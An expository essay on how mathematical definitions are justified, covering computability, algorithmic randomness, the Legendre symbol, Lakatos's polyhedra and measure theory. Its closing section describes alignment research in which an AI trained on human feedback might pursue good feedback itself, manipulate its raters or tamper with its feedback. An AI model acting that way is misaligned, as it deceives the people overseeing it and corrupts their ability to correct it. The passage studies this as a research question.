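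Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that the definitions cover the right functions but denies that Turing analysed the concept. Turing machines work on symbols, so someone has to say which symbols stand for which numbers. Suppose we number all computer programs. We write the number of each program that eventually stops as a string ending in 0, and every other number as a string ending in 1. A machine that reads the last symbol then "computes" which programs stop, although Turing proved that no machine can do this in ordinary notation. To exclude this trick, we have to require a notation that people can work out by an effective method, which is the concept we were trying to analyse. Rescorla's objection doesn't affect the agreement about ordinary notation, but it shows that a definition can cover the right cases without explaining the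 concept.

The definitions also agree only on which functions are computable. A one-tape machine needs on the order of n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, while a two-tape machine needs on the order of n. The equivalence theorems therefore give no reason to prefer one machine's step count as the measure of difficulty. Similarly, mutual information and maximal correlation agree on which pairs of variables are independent but disagree on how dependent the other pairs are.

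### Random sequences, from von Mises to Ville

A fair coin can land heads a million times in a row, yet nobody would call the result random. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed a definition of randomness for infinite sequences, which he called collectives. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, give his two requirements:

- The proportion of heads among the first n tosses approaches a limit as n grows.
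- The limit stays the same if we keep only the tosses picked out by a selection rule, which decides whether to keep each toss by looking only at earlier ones.

The alternating sequence 101010…, with 1 for heads, meets the first requirement with a limit of ½. It fails the second, because a rule that keeps every other toss, starting with the first, selects only heads. Von Mises imposed the second requirement because no gambling system should beat the odds.

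Von Mises did not say exactly what a rule was. If any mathematical function of the earlier tosses counts, no sequence satisfies the definition unless its limiting frequency of heads is 0 or 1, because for any particular sequence some function selects exactly the tosses that land heads. Karl Popper and others therefore allowed only rules that select a toss when a fixed pattern appears in a fixed number of preceding tosses. This allowed too few rules. Writing the whole numbers one after another in binary, 1 10 11 100 101…, gives a sequence that passes every such test, though anyone can predict each digit. Von Mises rejected this solution because he thought a predictable sequence could not be random.

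In 1935 Abraham Wald proposed a repair. He allowed any set of rules that can be put in a numbered list, such as all the rules expressible in a given logical system. For each rule, the probability that a fair coin produces a sequence that fails its test is 0. The combined probability of a numbered list of such events is also 0, so almost all sequences pass every test on the list. The definition was no longer vacuous, but it now depended on the choice of list. Church settled that choice in 1940 by taking all the computable rules. This was much less arbitrary than it would have been ten years earlier, because the definitions of "computable" had since turned out to agree.

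The repaired definition still included sequences that shouldn't count as random. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that, whatever list one chooses, some sequence passes every test with a limit of ½ even though heads never falls behind tails. With a fair coin, the probability that heads never falls behind is about 8% over 100 tosses, 0.8% over 10,000 and 0.08% over a million, and it approaches 0 as the number of tosses grows.

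No selection rule on the list exposes the excess of heads in Ville's sequence, because a rule can expose only a change in the limiting proportion. Call the number of heads minus the number of tails the lead. If the lead kept returning to 0, the toss after each tie would have to be heads, since heads never fall behind, and a rule that kept only those tosses would expose the sequence. The same is true of any other lowest level to which the lead keeps returning. So if the list includes these simple rules, the lead must grow without limit, but slowly compared with the number of tosses. For example, if the lead is 100 after 10,000 tosses and 1,000 after a million, the proportion of heads is 50.5% and then 50.05%, and it still approaches ½.

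A gambler who starts with £1 and stakes £1 on heads at every toss always has £1 plus the lead, so they never go broke and eventually have more than any given amount. Ville proposed defining randomness by betting strategies in general, including those that vary the stake. The gambler's capital under such a strategy is a martingale, meaning that at every stage it equals the average of what it would be after heads and after tails on the next toss. A sequence is random if no martingale on the list grows without limit. This definition fits von Mises's reason more closely than his own definition does.

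### Martin-Löf's definition and its equivalents

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf gave the definition of a random sequence that most researchers now start from. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), he set frequencies aside and considered every kind of statistical test. No sequence can avoid every property of probability 0, because "being exactly this sequence" is such a property. Martin-Löf therefore required a random sequence to avoid only the properties of probability 0 that a program can expose.

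A Martin-Löf test is a program that, for each whole number m, lists finite strings such that a sequence of fair coin tosses has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ of starting with one of them. A sequence fails the test if, for every m, it starts with a listed string. To test for "every second toss is heads", the program lists, for each m, all strings of 2m tosses with heads in the even places. There are 2ᵐ of these among 2²ᵐ possible strings, so the probability is 2⁻ᵐ. A sequence is random if it fails no test. Ville's sequence fails one, because a program can list the strings in which heads never falls behind tails.

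All of these tests can also be combined into one. If we number the tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, the combined test lists at level m everything that test 1 lists at level m + 1, test 2 lists at level m + 2, and so on. The total probability is at most 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵐ, so this is a legitimate test, and any sequence that fails one of the others fails it too.

Two other approaches lead to the same sequences. Andrei Kolmogorov's idea was that a random string has no description much shorter than itself, whereas a short program can print a million zeros. An infinite sequence is incompressible if, for some constant c, every program that prints its first n digits is at least n − c digits long. Claus-Peter Schnorr and Leonid Levin proved versions of the theorem that the incompressible sequences are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. Schnorr also proved that they are the sequences on which no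 martingale grows without limit, if we consider only martingales whose values a program can approximate from below. *Randomness* takes this agreement as evidence that Martin-Löf's definition matches the intuitive concept.

This is weaker evidence than the agreement about computability. With ordinary programs, no infinite sequence is incompressible, because the length of a program can itself carry information about the digits it prints. *Randomness* recounts that Schnorr and Levin introduced new versions of complexity to characterise randomness. Levin and Gregory Chaitin introduced the version now in common use, in which no program is the beginning of another. That restriction has another justification, since it lets a receiver tell where each message in a code ends. But researchers were partly looking for a measure of complexity that would give the right sequences, so it is less surprising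 that they found one.

Schnorr himself did not think Martin-Löf's definition was the right one. If a program can only approximate a martingale from below, a gambler may never find out how much to stake. Schnorr wanted tests that people could carry out, and *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) describes his two alternatives, computable randomness and Schnorr randomness, as more constructive. For computable randomness, a program must be able to calculate the martingale's values to any accuracy. Some sequences count as random under these definitions but not under Martin-Löf's.

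Christopher Porter argues in *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness* (2021) that the agreement is not evidence that these definitions capture the intuitive concept. He regards the theorems as instances of what he calls schematic equivalence. This view is attractive because Schnorr randomness also has equivalent definitions in terms of tests, betting and compression. Each of the three is a template with a blank for how much a program must be able to calculate. If we fill in the blanks in matching ways, the resulting definitions agree whichever way we choose, so their agreement isn't evidence for any particular choice.

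One can refute a definition of computability that is too narrow by producing a function that a clerk could calculate but the definition leaves out. Schnorr randomness can't be refuted in a comparable way, since nobody has everyday judgements about the sequences on which it differs from Martin-Löf's definition. In an earlier paper, *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), Porter recommends asking whether a definition captures a "notion of almost everywhere typicality" instead of which definition matches intuition. Many theorems state that something is true at almost every point. For example, a function that never decreases has a slope at almost every point. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and André Nies proved that the points at which every *computable* function of this kind has a slope are exactly the computably random ones. For the wider class of computable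 functions whose total rise and fall is finite, the points are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. Each definition is the right one for some theorem. Charlotte Werndl similarly found that definitions of randomness in ergodic theory have different justifications.

### Squeezing a concept between two definitions

Agreement between formal definitions would be more convincing if we could show that the informal concept agrees with them too. Geometers have long done this for the area of a circle. Whatever "area" means, a circle must have more of it than any polygon inside the circle and less than any polygon around it. For a circle of radius 1, the inner and outer regular polygons with 96 sides have areas of about 3.139 and 3.143. As the number of sides increases, both areas approach π, so the circle's area must be π.

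Georg Kreisel applied this idea to logic in *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs* (1967). Informally, an argument is valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, whatever the argument is about. Logicians have two formal definitions. An argument is derivable if the rules of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") lead from the premises to the conclusion. It is valid in all models if there is no set of objects, with an interpretation of the non-logical words, for which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Kreisel reasoned as follows:

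1. If an argument is derivable, it is informally valid. One can check that each rule is safe.
2. If an argument is informally valid, it is valid in all models. A model in which the premises are true and the conclusion false would be a counterexample.
3. If an argument is valid in all models, it is derivable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

Derivability is sufficient for informal validity, and validity in all models is necessary for it. By the theorem, every argument valid in all models is derivable, so all three coincide. This result is not trivial, because mathematicians sometimes reason about all sets at once, and there is no set of all sets to serve as the domain of a model. An argument might therefore be valid in every model and still fail when applied to all sets. Step 3 rules this out, since an argument valid in every model is derivable, and derivable arguments are valid even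 when they are about all sets.

Kreisel's argument needs an informal concept clear enough for people to accept the first two steps. "This is red, so it is coloured" is valid in one ordinary sense, but not because of its form, and it is not valid in all models. Someone with that sense in mind should reject step 2. Step 3 fails in second-order logic, where statements can be about every property of objects as well as every object, because no system of rules that people could check yields exactly the arguments that are valid in all models.

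The reader who gave the hash-function example in reply to Wentworth's essay made a suggestion of the same form, that actual information lies between correlation and mutual information. This is right if the claim is only about whether Y has any usable information about X. A nonzero correlation is sufficient, because a straight-line prediction of X from Y then does better than a guess made without Y. Mutual information must also be nonzero, since nobody can learn anything about X from a variable independent of it. But the claim is wrong about amounts. If X and Y are the same variable, equal to 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, their squared correlation is 1 but they share only about 0.08 bits.

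The suggestion has no closing theorem, and in general there can't be one. When Y = X² in the four-valued example, the correlation is 0, but anyone can use Y to work out the size of X. With the two hashes, the mutual information is high, but nobody can use it. Usable information therefore differs from both conditions. The two conditions do agree for jointly normal variables, because zero correlation then implies independence. The failed squeeze still identifies the disputed cases, which here involve either a nonlinear relation or a limit on computing power.

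### The Legendre symbol

Fruitfulness, which Carnap asked of any replacement concept, is evidence of a different kind. Tappenden illustrates it with the Legendre symbol. Take an odd prime p and ask which numbers leave the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by p. For 7, the nonzero remainders of squares are 1, 2 and 4. The Legendre symbol (a/p), which is not a fraction, is

- 1 if a has the same remainder as a square and p does not divide a,
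- −1 if a does not have the same remainder as a square,
- 0 if p divides a.

Its first job was to shorten the law of quadratic reciprocity. For two different odd primes p and q, the law connects the question whether p is a square as far as division by q is concerned with the same question the other way round. The answers are the same unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they are opposite. With the symbol, this becomes

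(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)/2 · (q−1)/2).

For example, the primes 3 and 7 both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. No square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, so (3/7) = −1. But 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, as 1² does, so (7/3) = 1. The product is −1, and the right side is (−1)^(1·3), which is also −1. For 5 and 11, both symbols equal 1, because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11, and 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. The law can also make a search unnecessary. The prime 1009 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, and 4 is a square, so the law shows that some square leaves remainder 5 when divided by 1009.

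The connection is surprising. D'Alessandro's *Proving Quadratic Reciprocity* quotes several mathematicians who could see no reason to expect it, since remainders on division by different primes are otherwise independent. But the symbol looks like a trick, because it only moves the separate cases from the law into the definition.

One reason to think the symbol is natural is that its values obey the simple rule (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p). For instance, neither 3 nor 5 has the same remainder as a square when divided by 7, but 15 does, which matches (−1)(−1) = 1. The law on its own doesn't require this rule for all m and n. If one recorded "not a square" as 0 and "divisible by p" as −1, the symbol would still distinguish the same three cases, but the rule would fail because 0·0 is not 1.

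The symbol later proved useful elsewhere. Gustav Dirichlet used a slightly more general version to reduce the eight cases of Gauss's first proof to two. Mathematicians then looked for similar laws about cubes and higher powers, which required them to extend the whole numbers. Nearly two centuries of work led to Emil Artin's reciprocity law and a function called the Artin symbol. The Legendre symbol is the special case of this function for ordinary numbers and squares. Tappenden admits that one can always invent a more general function that has a given function as a special case, and that most such functions are uninteresting. The Artin symbol is different because the theory around it connects parts of mathematics that had seemed unrelated, and mathematicians regard that theory as explaining the original law.

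Mathematicians disagree about which proof best explains quadratic reciprocity. D'Alessandro reports that some prefer a proof by Gauss and Gotthold Eisenstein that counts points on a grid, while others prefer one that uses algebraic number theory. He thinks the first makes the law easy to see and the second shows where it belongs in a wider theory. Tappenden assumes the second kind of explanation when he claims that the best definition of the Legendre symbol is now "a special case of the Artin symbol". The disagreement affects this claim more than it affects the evidence that the symbol is natural, because people who prefer to count points still have the product rule and Dirichlet's shorter proof as evidence.

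Corfield (2005), in *Mathematical Kinds, or Being Kind to Mathematics*, gives an example of a definition that has no further use. Reversing the digits of 13 gives 31, also a prime. In other bases, the reversal of thirteen is nearly always prime, but it is 8 in base 6 and 1 in base 13. Corfield invents the word "cubeprime" for any number that is a prime or a perfect cube, so that the reversal of thirteen is cubeprime in every base. The same law holds for 2, 3, 5 and 7, but it fails for 11, so he has to invent another word. By contrast, 13 = 2² + 3² is an instance of a law that needs no invented words: an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.

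### Prime and irreducible

Two definitions can be equivalent in one number system but not in a larger one, and the difference may show which of them earlier results depended on. Algebraic number theorists call a number "irreducible" if it meets the textbook definition of "prime" that Caldwell quotes, which rules out zero, units and products of two non-units. They call p "prime" if it is neither zero nor a unit and, whenever it divides a product bc, it divides b or c. The two definitions are equivalent for ordinary whole numbers.

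They disagree among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Here

6 = 2·3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

We can show that 2 is irreducible using the norm of a + b√−5, defined as a² + 5b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the only numbers with norm 1 are the units, 1 and −1. Since 2 has norm 4, a factorisation into two non-units would need factors with norm 2, but a² + 5b² is never 2. It is never 3 either, so 3, with norm 9, and 1 ± √−5, with norm 6, are also irreducible. Yet 2 is not prime, because it divides 6, the product of 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5, but divides neither factor, since half of either one is not in the system.

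So 6 has two different factorisations into irreducible numbers, and multiplying by units can't turn one into the other. This can't happen if the factors in one of the factorisations are all prime in the second sense, because each of them must divide some factor in the other, and one can match them up and cancel. Unique factorisation of ordinary whole numbers therefore depends on the fact that irreducible whole numbers are also prime in the second sense, which is easy to overlook if one only works with whole numbers. Richard Dedekind later restored unique factorisation in systems like this one by factorising certain sets of numbers, called ideals, and the property that defines a prime ideal corresponds to the second definition.

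Tappenden thinks mathematicians learned something when they chose the second definition, and that it matters little whether we say the word changed its meaning or people changed their minds about primes. He compares this to the case of kinetic energy, which physicists once defined as ½mv². After Einstein, it would be misleading to say either that they had discovered a mistake about kinetic energy or that they had merely adopted a more convenient definition.

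### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, is a more recent example of fruitfulness. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted yet, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7. It treats the probability of each claim as the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. The prices change every day as a computer proves more theorems. They satisfy the paper's condition if no trader who works out each day's trades reasonably fast can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

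This condition applies von Mises's ban on gambling systems to mathematics, and it implies many properties that aren't written into it. Suppose the price of some claim kept falling below 40p and rising above 60p forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one ticket below 40p and sell it above 60p, making at least 20p each time and never risking more than 40p. So prices must settle down. Or suppose the prices of a claim and its negation settled at 40p and 50p. Buying both would cost 90p and pay £1 whichever was true, so in the long run the two prices must add up to £1. Garrabrant and his co-authors derive many other properties, and show that the condition can be met by giving an algorithm that meets it. Earlier writers had proposed several of these properties as desiderata, and the fact that the condition implies them without listing them is good evidence for it.

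The idea of an unexploitable market leaves open which traders to consider. The paper allows only traders whose number of computing steps on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Computer scientists conventionally count this as "reasonably fast", but nothing in the idea of an unexploitable market favors this limit over others. A wider class of traders would give a stronger condition, and an algorithm that met it would need more computing time. Prices must settle down under any choice that includes simple traders like the one above. But the choice affects which patterns the prices have to reflect, not only how the result is proved, just as Wald's definition of randomness depended on his list of rules.

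The condition also concerns only the long run, so it doesn't guarantee good probabilities by any given day. Prices could be absurd for the first million days and still satisfy it. Martin-Löf's definition has the same limitation, since a random sequence stays random with a million zeros added to the front.

### Natural for whom?

Philosophers have argued about naturalness mostly with physical examples. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not grue. David Lewis listed what a distinction between natural and unnatural properties would explain, including why some things are really similar and why some generalisations are laws of nature while others are accidents.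 Tappenden observes that most of the list also applies to mathematics. Leonhard Euler conjectured a form of the reciprocity law from particular cases decades before Gauss proved it, so the properties he used supported predictions, as "green" does. Those properties cause nothing, which is a difficulty for philosophers who explain naturalness by causes.

One objection is that a property is natural only relative to somebody's interests. Zoologists and fishmongers want different definitions of "fish", and mathematicians might prefer the Legendre symbol only because short formulas suit human minds. Corfield also asks whether mathematical kinds depend on varying human interests.

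Tappenden answers that whether the Legendre symbol is natural is itself a mathematical question with a detailed answer. The reasons to call it natural include its product rule, its place in Artin's theory and its links with other fields. Its inventor could not have arranged any of these by writing the definition neatly. Tappenden argues that these reasons are as good as the ones chemists and biologists have for their classifications, so anyone who dismisses them as mere convenience should dismiss the scientific reasons too. He accepts that this won't persuade someone willing to dismiss both, and leaves that dispute aside.

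His answer is convincing against people who trust classifications in science but not in mathematics. It also allows people's interests to matter, because he says that the choice between the two definitions of "prime" depends on the context. Someone who works only with whole numbers has little reason to care which one the textbook uses. Although interests can affect whether anyone studies numbers of the form a + b√−5, they have no effect on whether 2 divides 1 + √−5.

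## When a tailored definition is a sound tool

Mathematicians sometimes admire a definition because somebody fitted it to a theorem. Tappenden quotes a remark about Stokes' theorem from Michael Spivak's 1965 calculus textbook. Spivak wrote that the theorem is trivial, that it is trivial "because the terms appearing in it have been properly defined", and that it has significant consequences. The theorem is

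∫_M dω = ∫_∂M ω,

where M is a region and ∂M is its boundary. In the plane, ω has the form P dx + Q dy, where P and Q depend on x and y, and one adds it up while going anticlockwise around the boundary. The definition of dω is (∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y) dx dy, which one adds up over the whole region.

The minus sign and the anticlockwise direction are, in a sense, chosen to make the theorem work. With these choices, the theorem for a square follows directly from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If two squares share an edge, the paths around them follow it in opposite directions, so the two contributions cancel. For a region made of many squares, only the contributions from the outer boundary remain.

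Evidence from outside the theorem also supports the definitions. If ω is x dy, then dω is dx dy, so adding up x dy around the boundary of a region should give its area. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), y doesn't change along the bottom side and x is 0 along the left side, so only the sloping side contributes. It contributes 6, which matches the usual formula for the area, ½·4·3. People knew that formula long before anyone defined dω, so nobody could have adjusted the answer to suit the definition.

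### Two ways to answer a counterexample

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a classroom discussing a conjecture of Euler's. If a polyhedron has V vertices, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This loses one face and nothing else, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
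2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove triangles from the outside, one at a time and in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The total stays the same, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it is a counterexample to Euler's conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to declare that this object is not a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. For example, requiring a polyhedron to have a single connected surface excludes the hollow cube, because its inner and outer surfaces don't touch. But a picture frame with mitred corners has a connected surface, and it gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Werndl (2009) points out in *Justifying Definitions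 in Mathematics* that monster-barring takes no account of the proof, so nobody knows whether the conjecture is true of the objects that remain.

The other response is to find the step of the proof that fails. If you cut a face out of the hollow cube's outer surface, the inner surface is still closed and can't be stretched flat. The frame's surface can't be stretched flat either, because of the tunnel through the middle. Step 1 fails for both objects, so one condition excludes both: it must be possible to flatten the surface after removing a face.

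A cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face meets this condition but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Step 2 fails because the top face is a ring around the smaller cube, and a line across the ring adds an edge without creating a new face. The missing face accounts for the error of 1, and the remedy is to require that no face has a hole.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on Lakatos' Undone Work* (Nagler, Pillin and Sarikaya, 2022) describes the general method by which mathematicians turn the "guilty lemma", the assumption responsible for the error, into a condition of the theorem. Enough of these conditions may together define a new concept, and such a definition is called proof-generated.

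The method has a drawback. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, notes that after the repair the picture frame satisfies the theorem trivially, because the theorem now covers only polyhedra that meet its conditions. He asks whether that should satisfy anyone who wanted a law about polyhedra in general. Lakatos's further rule for this situation is to look for a more general law, perhaps by adding a quantity that is zero in the original cases. Here that quantity is the number of tunnels, g. For a connected surface whose faces have no holes, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, which gives 0 for the frame. Examining step 1 shows that tunnels matter, and someone who had merely excluded the frame would have had no reason to count them.

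Monster-barring is not always a mistake. Zayton (2022), in *Open texture, rigor, and proof*, discusses disputed solids for which existing usage doesn't settle whether the word "polyhedron" applies. Mathematicians then have to decide, and they may have reasons other than saving a theorem. The solid might share important features with other polyhedra, meet a working definition already in use, or ruin other proofs. A geometer who had always studied single surfaces could exclude the hollow cube without having heard of Euler's formula. The exclusion is ad hoc if saving the formula is the only reason for it.

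### Uniform convergence and measurable sets

Cauchy claimed to have proved that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous. The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, are a counterexample. As n grows, xⁿ approaches 0 if x is less than 1 but stays at 1 if x = 1, so the limit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

A natural proof that the limit f is continuous at a point a uses the inequality

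|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(a)| + |fₙ(a) − f(a)|.

We first choose n large enough to make the first and last terms small. Since fₙ is continuous, we can then make the middle term small by moving x close to a. But because we choose n before x, the same n must work for every x near a, and convergence at each point guarantees only that each x has some n large enough for it. To bring xⁿ below 0.1, n must be at least 22 if x is 0.9, 230 if x is 0.99 and 2,302 if x is 0.999. No single n works for every x below 1, so the proof fails at a = 1.

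The missing condition is uniform convergence. A sequence of functions fₙ converges uniformly to f if, for every positive ε, there is a single N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and all x in the domain. The functions xⁿ don't converge uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1, but they do on the interval from 0 to 0.9, because an N that works for 0.9 also works for every smaller x in the interval.

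According to Currie, Philipp Seidel discovered this condition by examining Cauchy's proof. Niels Henrik Abel had earlier found a counterexample and responded by restricting such theorems to functions that can be written as power series. This avoided the exceptions but excluded many functions for which the theorem is true.

Uniform convergence turned out to be useful for other purposes. If two graphs are within ε of each other everywhere, the areas under them differ by at most ε times the length of the interval. Uniform convergence therefore guarantees that the areas under the functions approach the area under the limit. Without uniform convergence, the areas may not approach that value. For example, let fₙ be a triangular spike of height 2n between 0 and 1/n, and 0 elsewhere. Every spike has area 1, but at each point the values are eventually 0, so the area under the limit is 0.

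Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set looks much stranger. The outer measure μ*(S) of a set S of points on a line is, roughly, the smallest total length of intervals that cover it. For very irregular sets, outer measures don't always add up as lengths should: two sets with no points in common can have a union whose outer measure is less than the sum of theirs. Carathéodory called a set A measurable if, for every set T,

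μ*(T) = μ*(T ∩ A) + μ*(T \ A),

where T ∩ A is the part of T inside A and T \ A is the part outside. It is hard to see at first why A should have to split every T in this way, including sets far more irregular than A.

The reason appears when one tries to prove that the union of two measurable sets A and B is measurable. Use A to split T, and then use B to split T \ A. This gives

μ*(T) = μ*(T ∩ A) + μ*((T \ A) ∩ B) + μ*(T \ (A ∪ B)).

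The first two pieces make up the part of T inside A ∪ B. A splits that part into exactly those pieces, so their outer measures add up to its outer measure. So A ∪ B splits T as required. The proof applies the condition for B to T \ A, which may be an irregular set, so it helps that the definition covers every T.

Werndl quotes Paul Halmos, who thought the best justification for this definition was its "possibly surprising but absolute complete success as a tool" for proving the extension theorem, which extends a measure from simple sets, such as intervals, to a much larger class. Henri Lebesgue had earlier defined a subset of an interval as measurable if its outer measure and that of the rest of the interval add up to the interval's length. This is Carathéodory's condition with the interval as the only T, and for such subsets the two definitions are equivalent. The version that suits the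 proof therefore agrees with one that is easy to understand. That is a further reason to trust it, so Lakatos went too far when he concluded that it is "not at all interesting" whether the definition is intuitive.

### Werndl's other kinds of justification

Werndl wanted to know how common proof-generated definitions are, so she studied the main definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, the mathematics of how systems that follow a fixed rule behave in the long run. She found three other kinds of justification for definitions.

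A definition has a natural-world justification when it captures an informal idea that helps people describe or understand nature. Her example is Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which is the highest average amount of information per step that one can get from a system by repeating a measurement with finitely many outcomes at every step. It is 1 bit for repeated tosses of a fair coin and log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, for repeated rolls of a fair die.

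This definition is also proof-generated. Mathematicians had conjectured that two systems could be spectrally the same without being equivalent. The coin and die systems are spectrally the same but have different entropies. Equivalent systems must have equal entropy, so the conjecture is true. The proof needs the maximum over all measurements, because recording only whether each roll of the die was even would yield 1 bit per step, the same as the coin.

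Condition-justification begins with a question. A system is ergodic if it can't be divided into two parts, each with positive probability, that states never leave. Eberhard Hopf asked what a system must be like for two copies of it, running side by side, to be ergodic as a pair. Being ergodic is not enough. A clock hand that moves by the same irrational fraction of a circle at every step is ergodic, but two such hands always keep the same angle between them. Pairs less than 90° apart stay less than 90° apart, so the system of two hands is not ergodic. The answer to Hopf's question is weak mixing. In one form, it requires that for all sets of states A and B, the average of

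|μ(TⁱA ∩ B) − μ(A)μ(B)|

over the first n steps approaches 0 as n grows. Here μ is probability and TⁱA is the set of states that A's states reach after i steps. Roughly, at almost all sufficiently distant times, knowing where the system started hardly helps to predict where it is.

A tailored definition is simpler to justify when it only drops a redundant requirement. Measure theory, for example, uses collections of sets called σ-algebras. One definition requires such a collection to contain the whole space, the complement of each of its sets, and the union and intersection of any sequence of its sets. Many textbooks leave out the requirement about intersections because it follows from the others: an intersection is the complement of the union of the complements. The shorter definition is easier to check, though the longer one may be easier for a beginner to understand.

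Mistaking one kind of justification for another can cause errors. A Bernoulli system is one equivalent to repeated rolls of a die that need not be fair. Donald Ornstein's definition requires a way of dividing the system's states into cells such that (i) the cells the system occupies at different times are independent, and (ii) the full record of cells determines the state. Werndl criticises philosophers who used only condition (i) to explain why such systems are random. In her counterexample, a rule moves points around within each horizontal slice of a cube. A record of whether a point is in the left or right half looks like a series of coin tosses, but the point's height never changes. This system meets (i) but is not a Bernoulli system. Ornstein needed (ii) because he was looking for a condition equivalent to an existing definition, so there is no reason to expect each clause to express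 part of the everyday idea of randomness.

Werndl mainly criticizes Lakatos for missing this variety. Of the definitions she studied, only Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is proof-generated. Lakatos also never observed that different arguments can justify the same definition in different ways, as they do for entropy and weak mixing. She finds other kinds of justification even in the subjects he discussed, including the σ-algebras associated with Carathéodory's measurable sets.

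Her case study supports the criticism well. Her broader claim, that nearly every subject with explicit definitions has several reasonable kinds of justification, rests on her knowledge of mathematics, not a survey. She also admits it is unclear how widely Lakatos meant his ideas to apply. A harder problem is that condition-justification requires the equivalence to be "natural", and she doesn't explain in general what that means. Every definition is equivalent to some condition, so an author can always find one. Her requirement that the condition be specified beforehand is the best protection against this. Hopf had his question before he arrived at weak mixing, whereas the authors Aczél complained about started with a formula and then looked for properties to characterise it.

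### Abbreviations, one-sided definitions and working definitions

Some tailored definitions need much less justification because their authors claim less for them. One example is the definition of a "peak" in a common proof that every infinite sequence of numbers contains an infinite subsequence that never increases or one that never decreases. A term is a peak if no later term is larger. If there are infinitely many peaks, they form a subsequence that never increases. If not, every term after the last peak (or every term, if there are no peaks) has a larger term after it, so one can pick out an increasing subsequence. The proof works whether or not this definition captures the ordinary idea of a peak, and it works even for a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, …, which has no peaks.

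*Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* emphasises that such shorthand makes proofs shorter and clearer. If each of twenty definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes more than a million copies of the original term. An abbreviation needs more scrutiny when it appears in a theorem's statement, because readers who skip the proof may rely on it.

A one-sided definition gives a condition that is sufficient for something but not necessary, or necessary but not sufficient. Uniform convergence is sufficient for a sequence of continuous functions to have a continuous limit, but it isn't necessary, so its absence doesn't show that the limit is discontinuous. The functions xⁿ(1 − xⁿ) approach 0 at every point from 0 to 1, so their limit is continuous, but they don't converge uniformly because each of them reaches ¼ where xⁿ = ½. Currie therefore overstates the result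 in suggesting that Seidel's condition separates exactly the cases where the theorem holds from those where it doesn't.

A necessary condition is safe in the opposite direction. If p is prime, then 2ᵖ − 2 is a multiple of p. A number that fails this test is not prime, but some composite numbers also pass, such as 341 = 11·31. Number theorists call these composite numbers "pseudoprimes", which makes clear that they are not prime even though they pass the test.

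Whether a condition is necessary or sufficient matters most when somebody else chooses the cases. If you treat a necessary condition for primality as sufficient, an adversary can look for a composite number that meets it, such as 341, which passes the base-2 Fermat test. The engineers in Wentworth's story made this kind of mistake with zero correlation, which is necessary but not sufficient for independence. A sufficient condition may exclude too much, as Abel's restriction to power series did, but then the user misses good cases rather than accepting bad ones.

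A working definition is one that its author expects to replace. Alignment researchers use such definitions in what they call deconfusion. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* quotes a description of this as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". It also lists Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), which describes a cooperative game with two roles. Builder proposes a plan for making an AI system safe and states its assumptions, and Breaker looks for counterexamples. Builder then gives a more detailed argument or adds an assumption. Breaker should prefer objections that rule out many similar plans at once. Terms that keep causing trouble, such as "agent" and "optimisation", most need better definitions.

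Demski's main example is a plan to teach an AI system what people want by giving it feedback. Breaker points out that the feedback would also be consistent with the goal of getting good feedback, and that a system with this goal might manipulate the people giving it. One repair is to ask people to judge hypothetical situations, including ones in which the system has tampered with its feedback, so they can mark tampering as bad. Breaker replies that the system might manipulate whoever makes those judgements. As in Lakatos's classroom, each counterexample shows which assumption to examine next.

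Alex Turner objected that this game encourages people to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring only a small, contorted set of solutions. He thought researchers could settle some of these questions by experiment. Demski replied that Builder can argue that a danger is improbable or test for it, though he doubted that tests on today's systems would reveal much about far more capable ones. Turner's worry also applies to definitions, because someone who adds a clause for every imaginable counterexample may end up excluding most of the cases they cared about.

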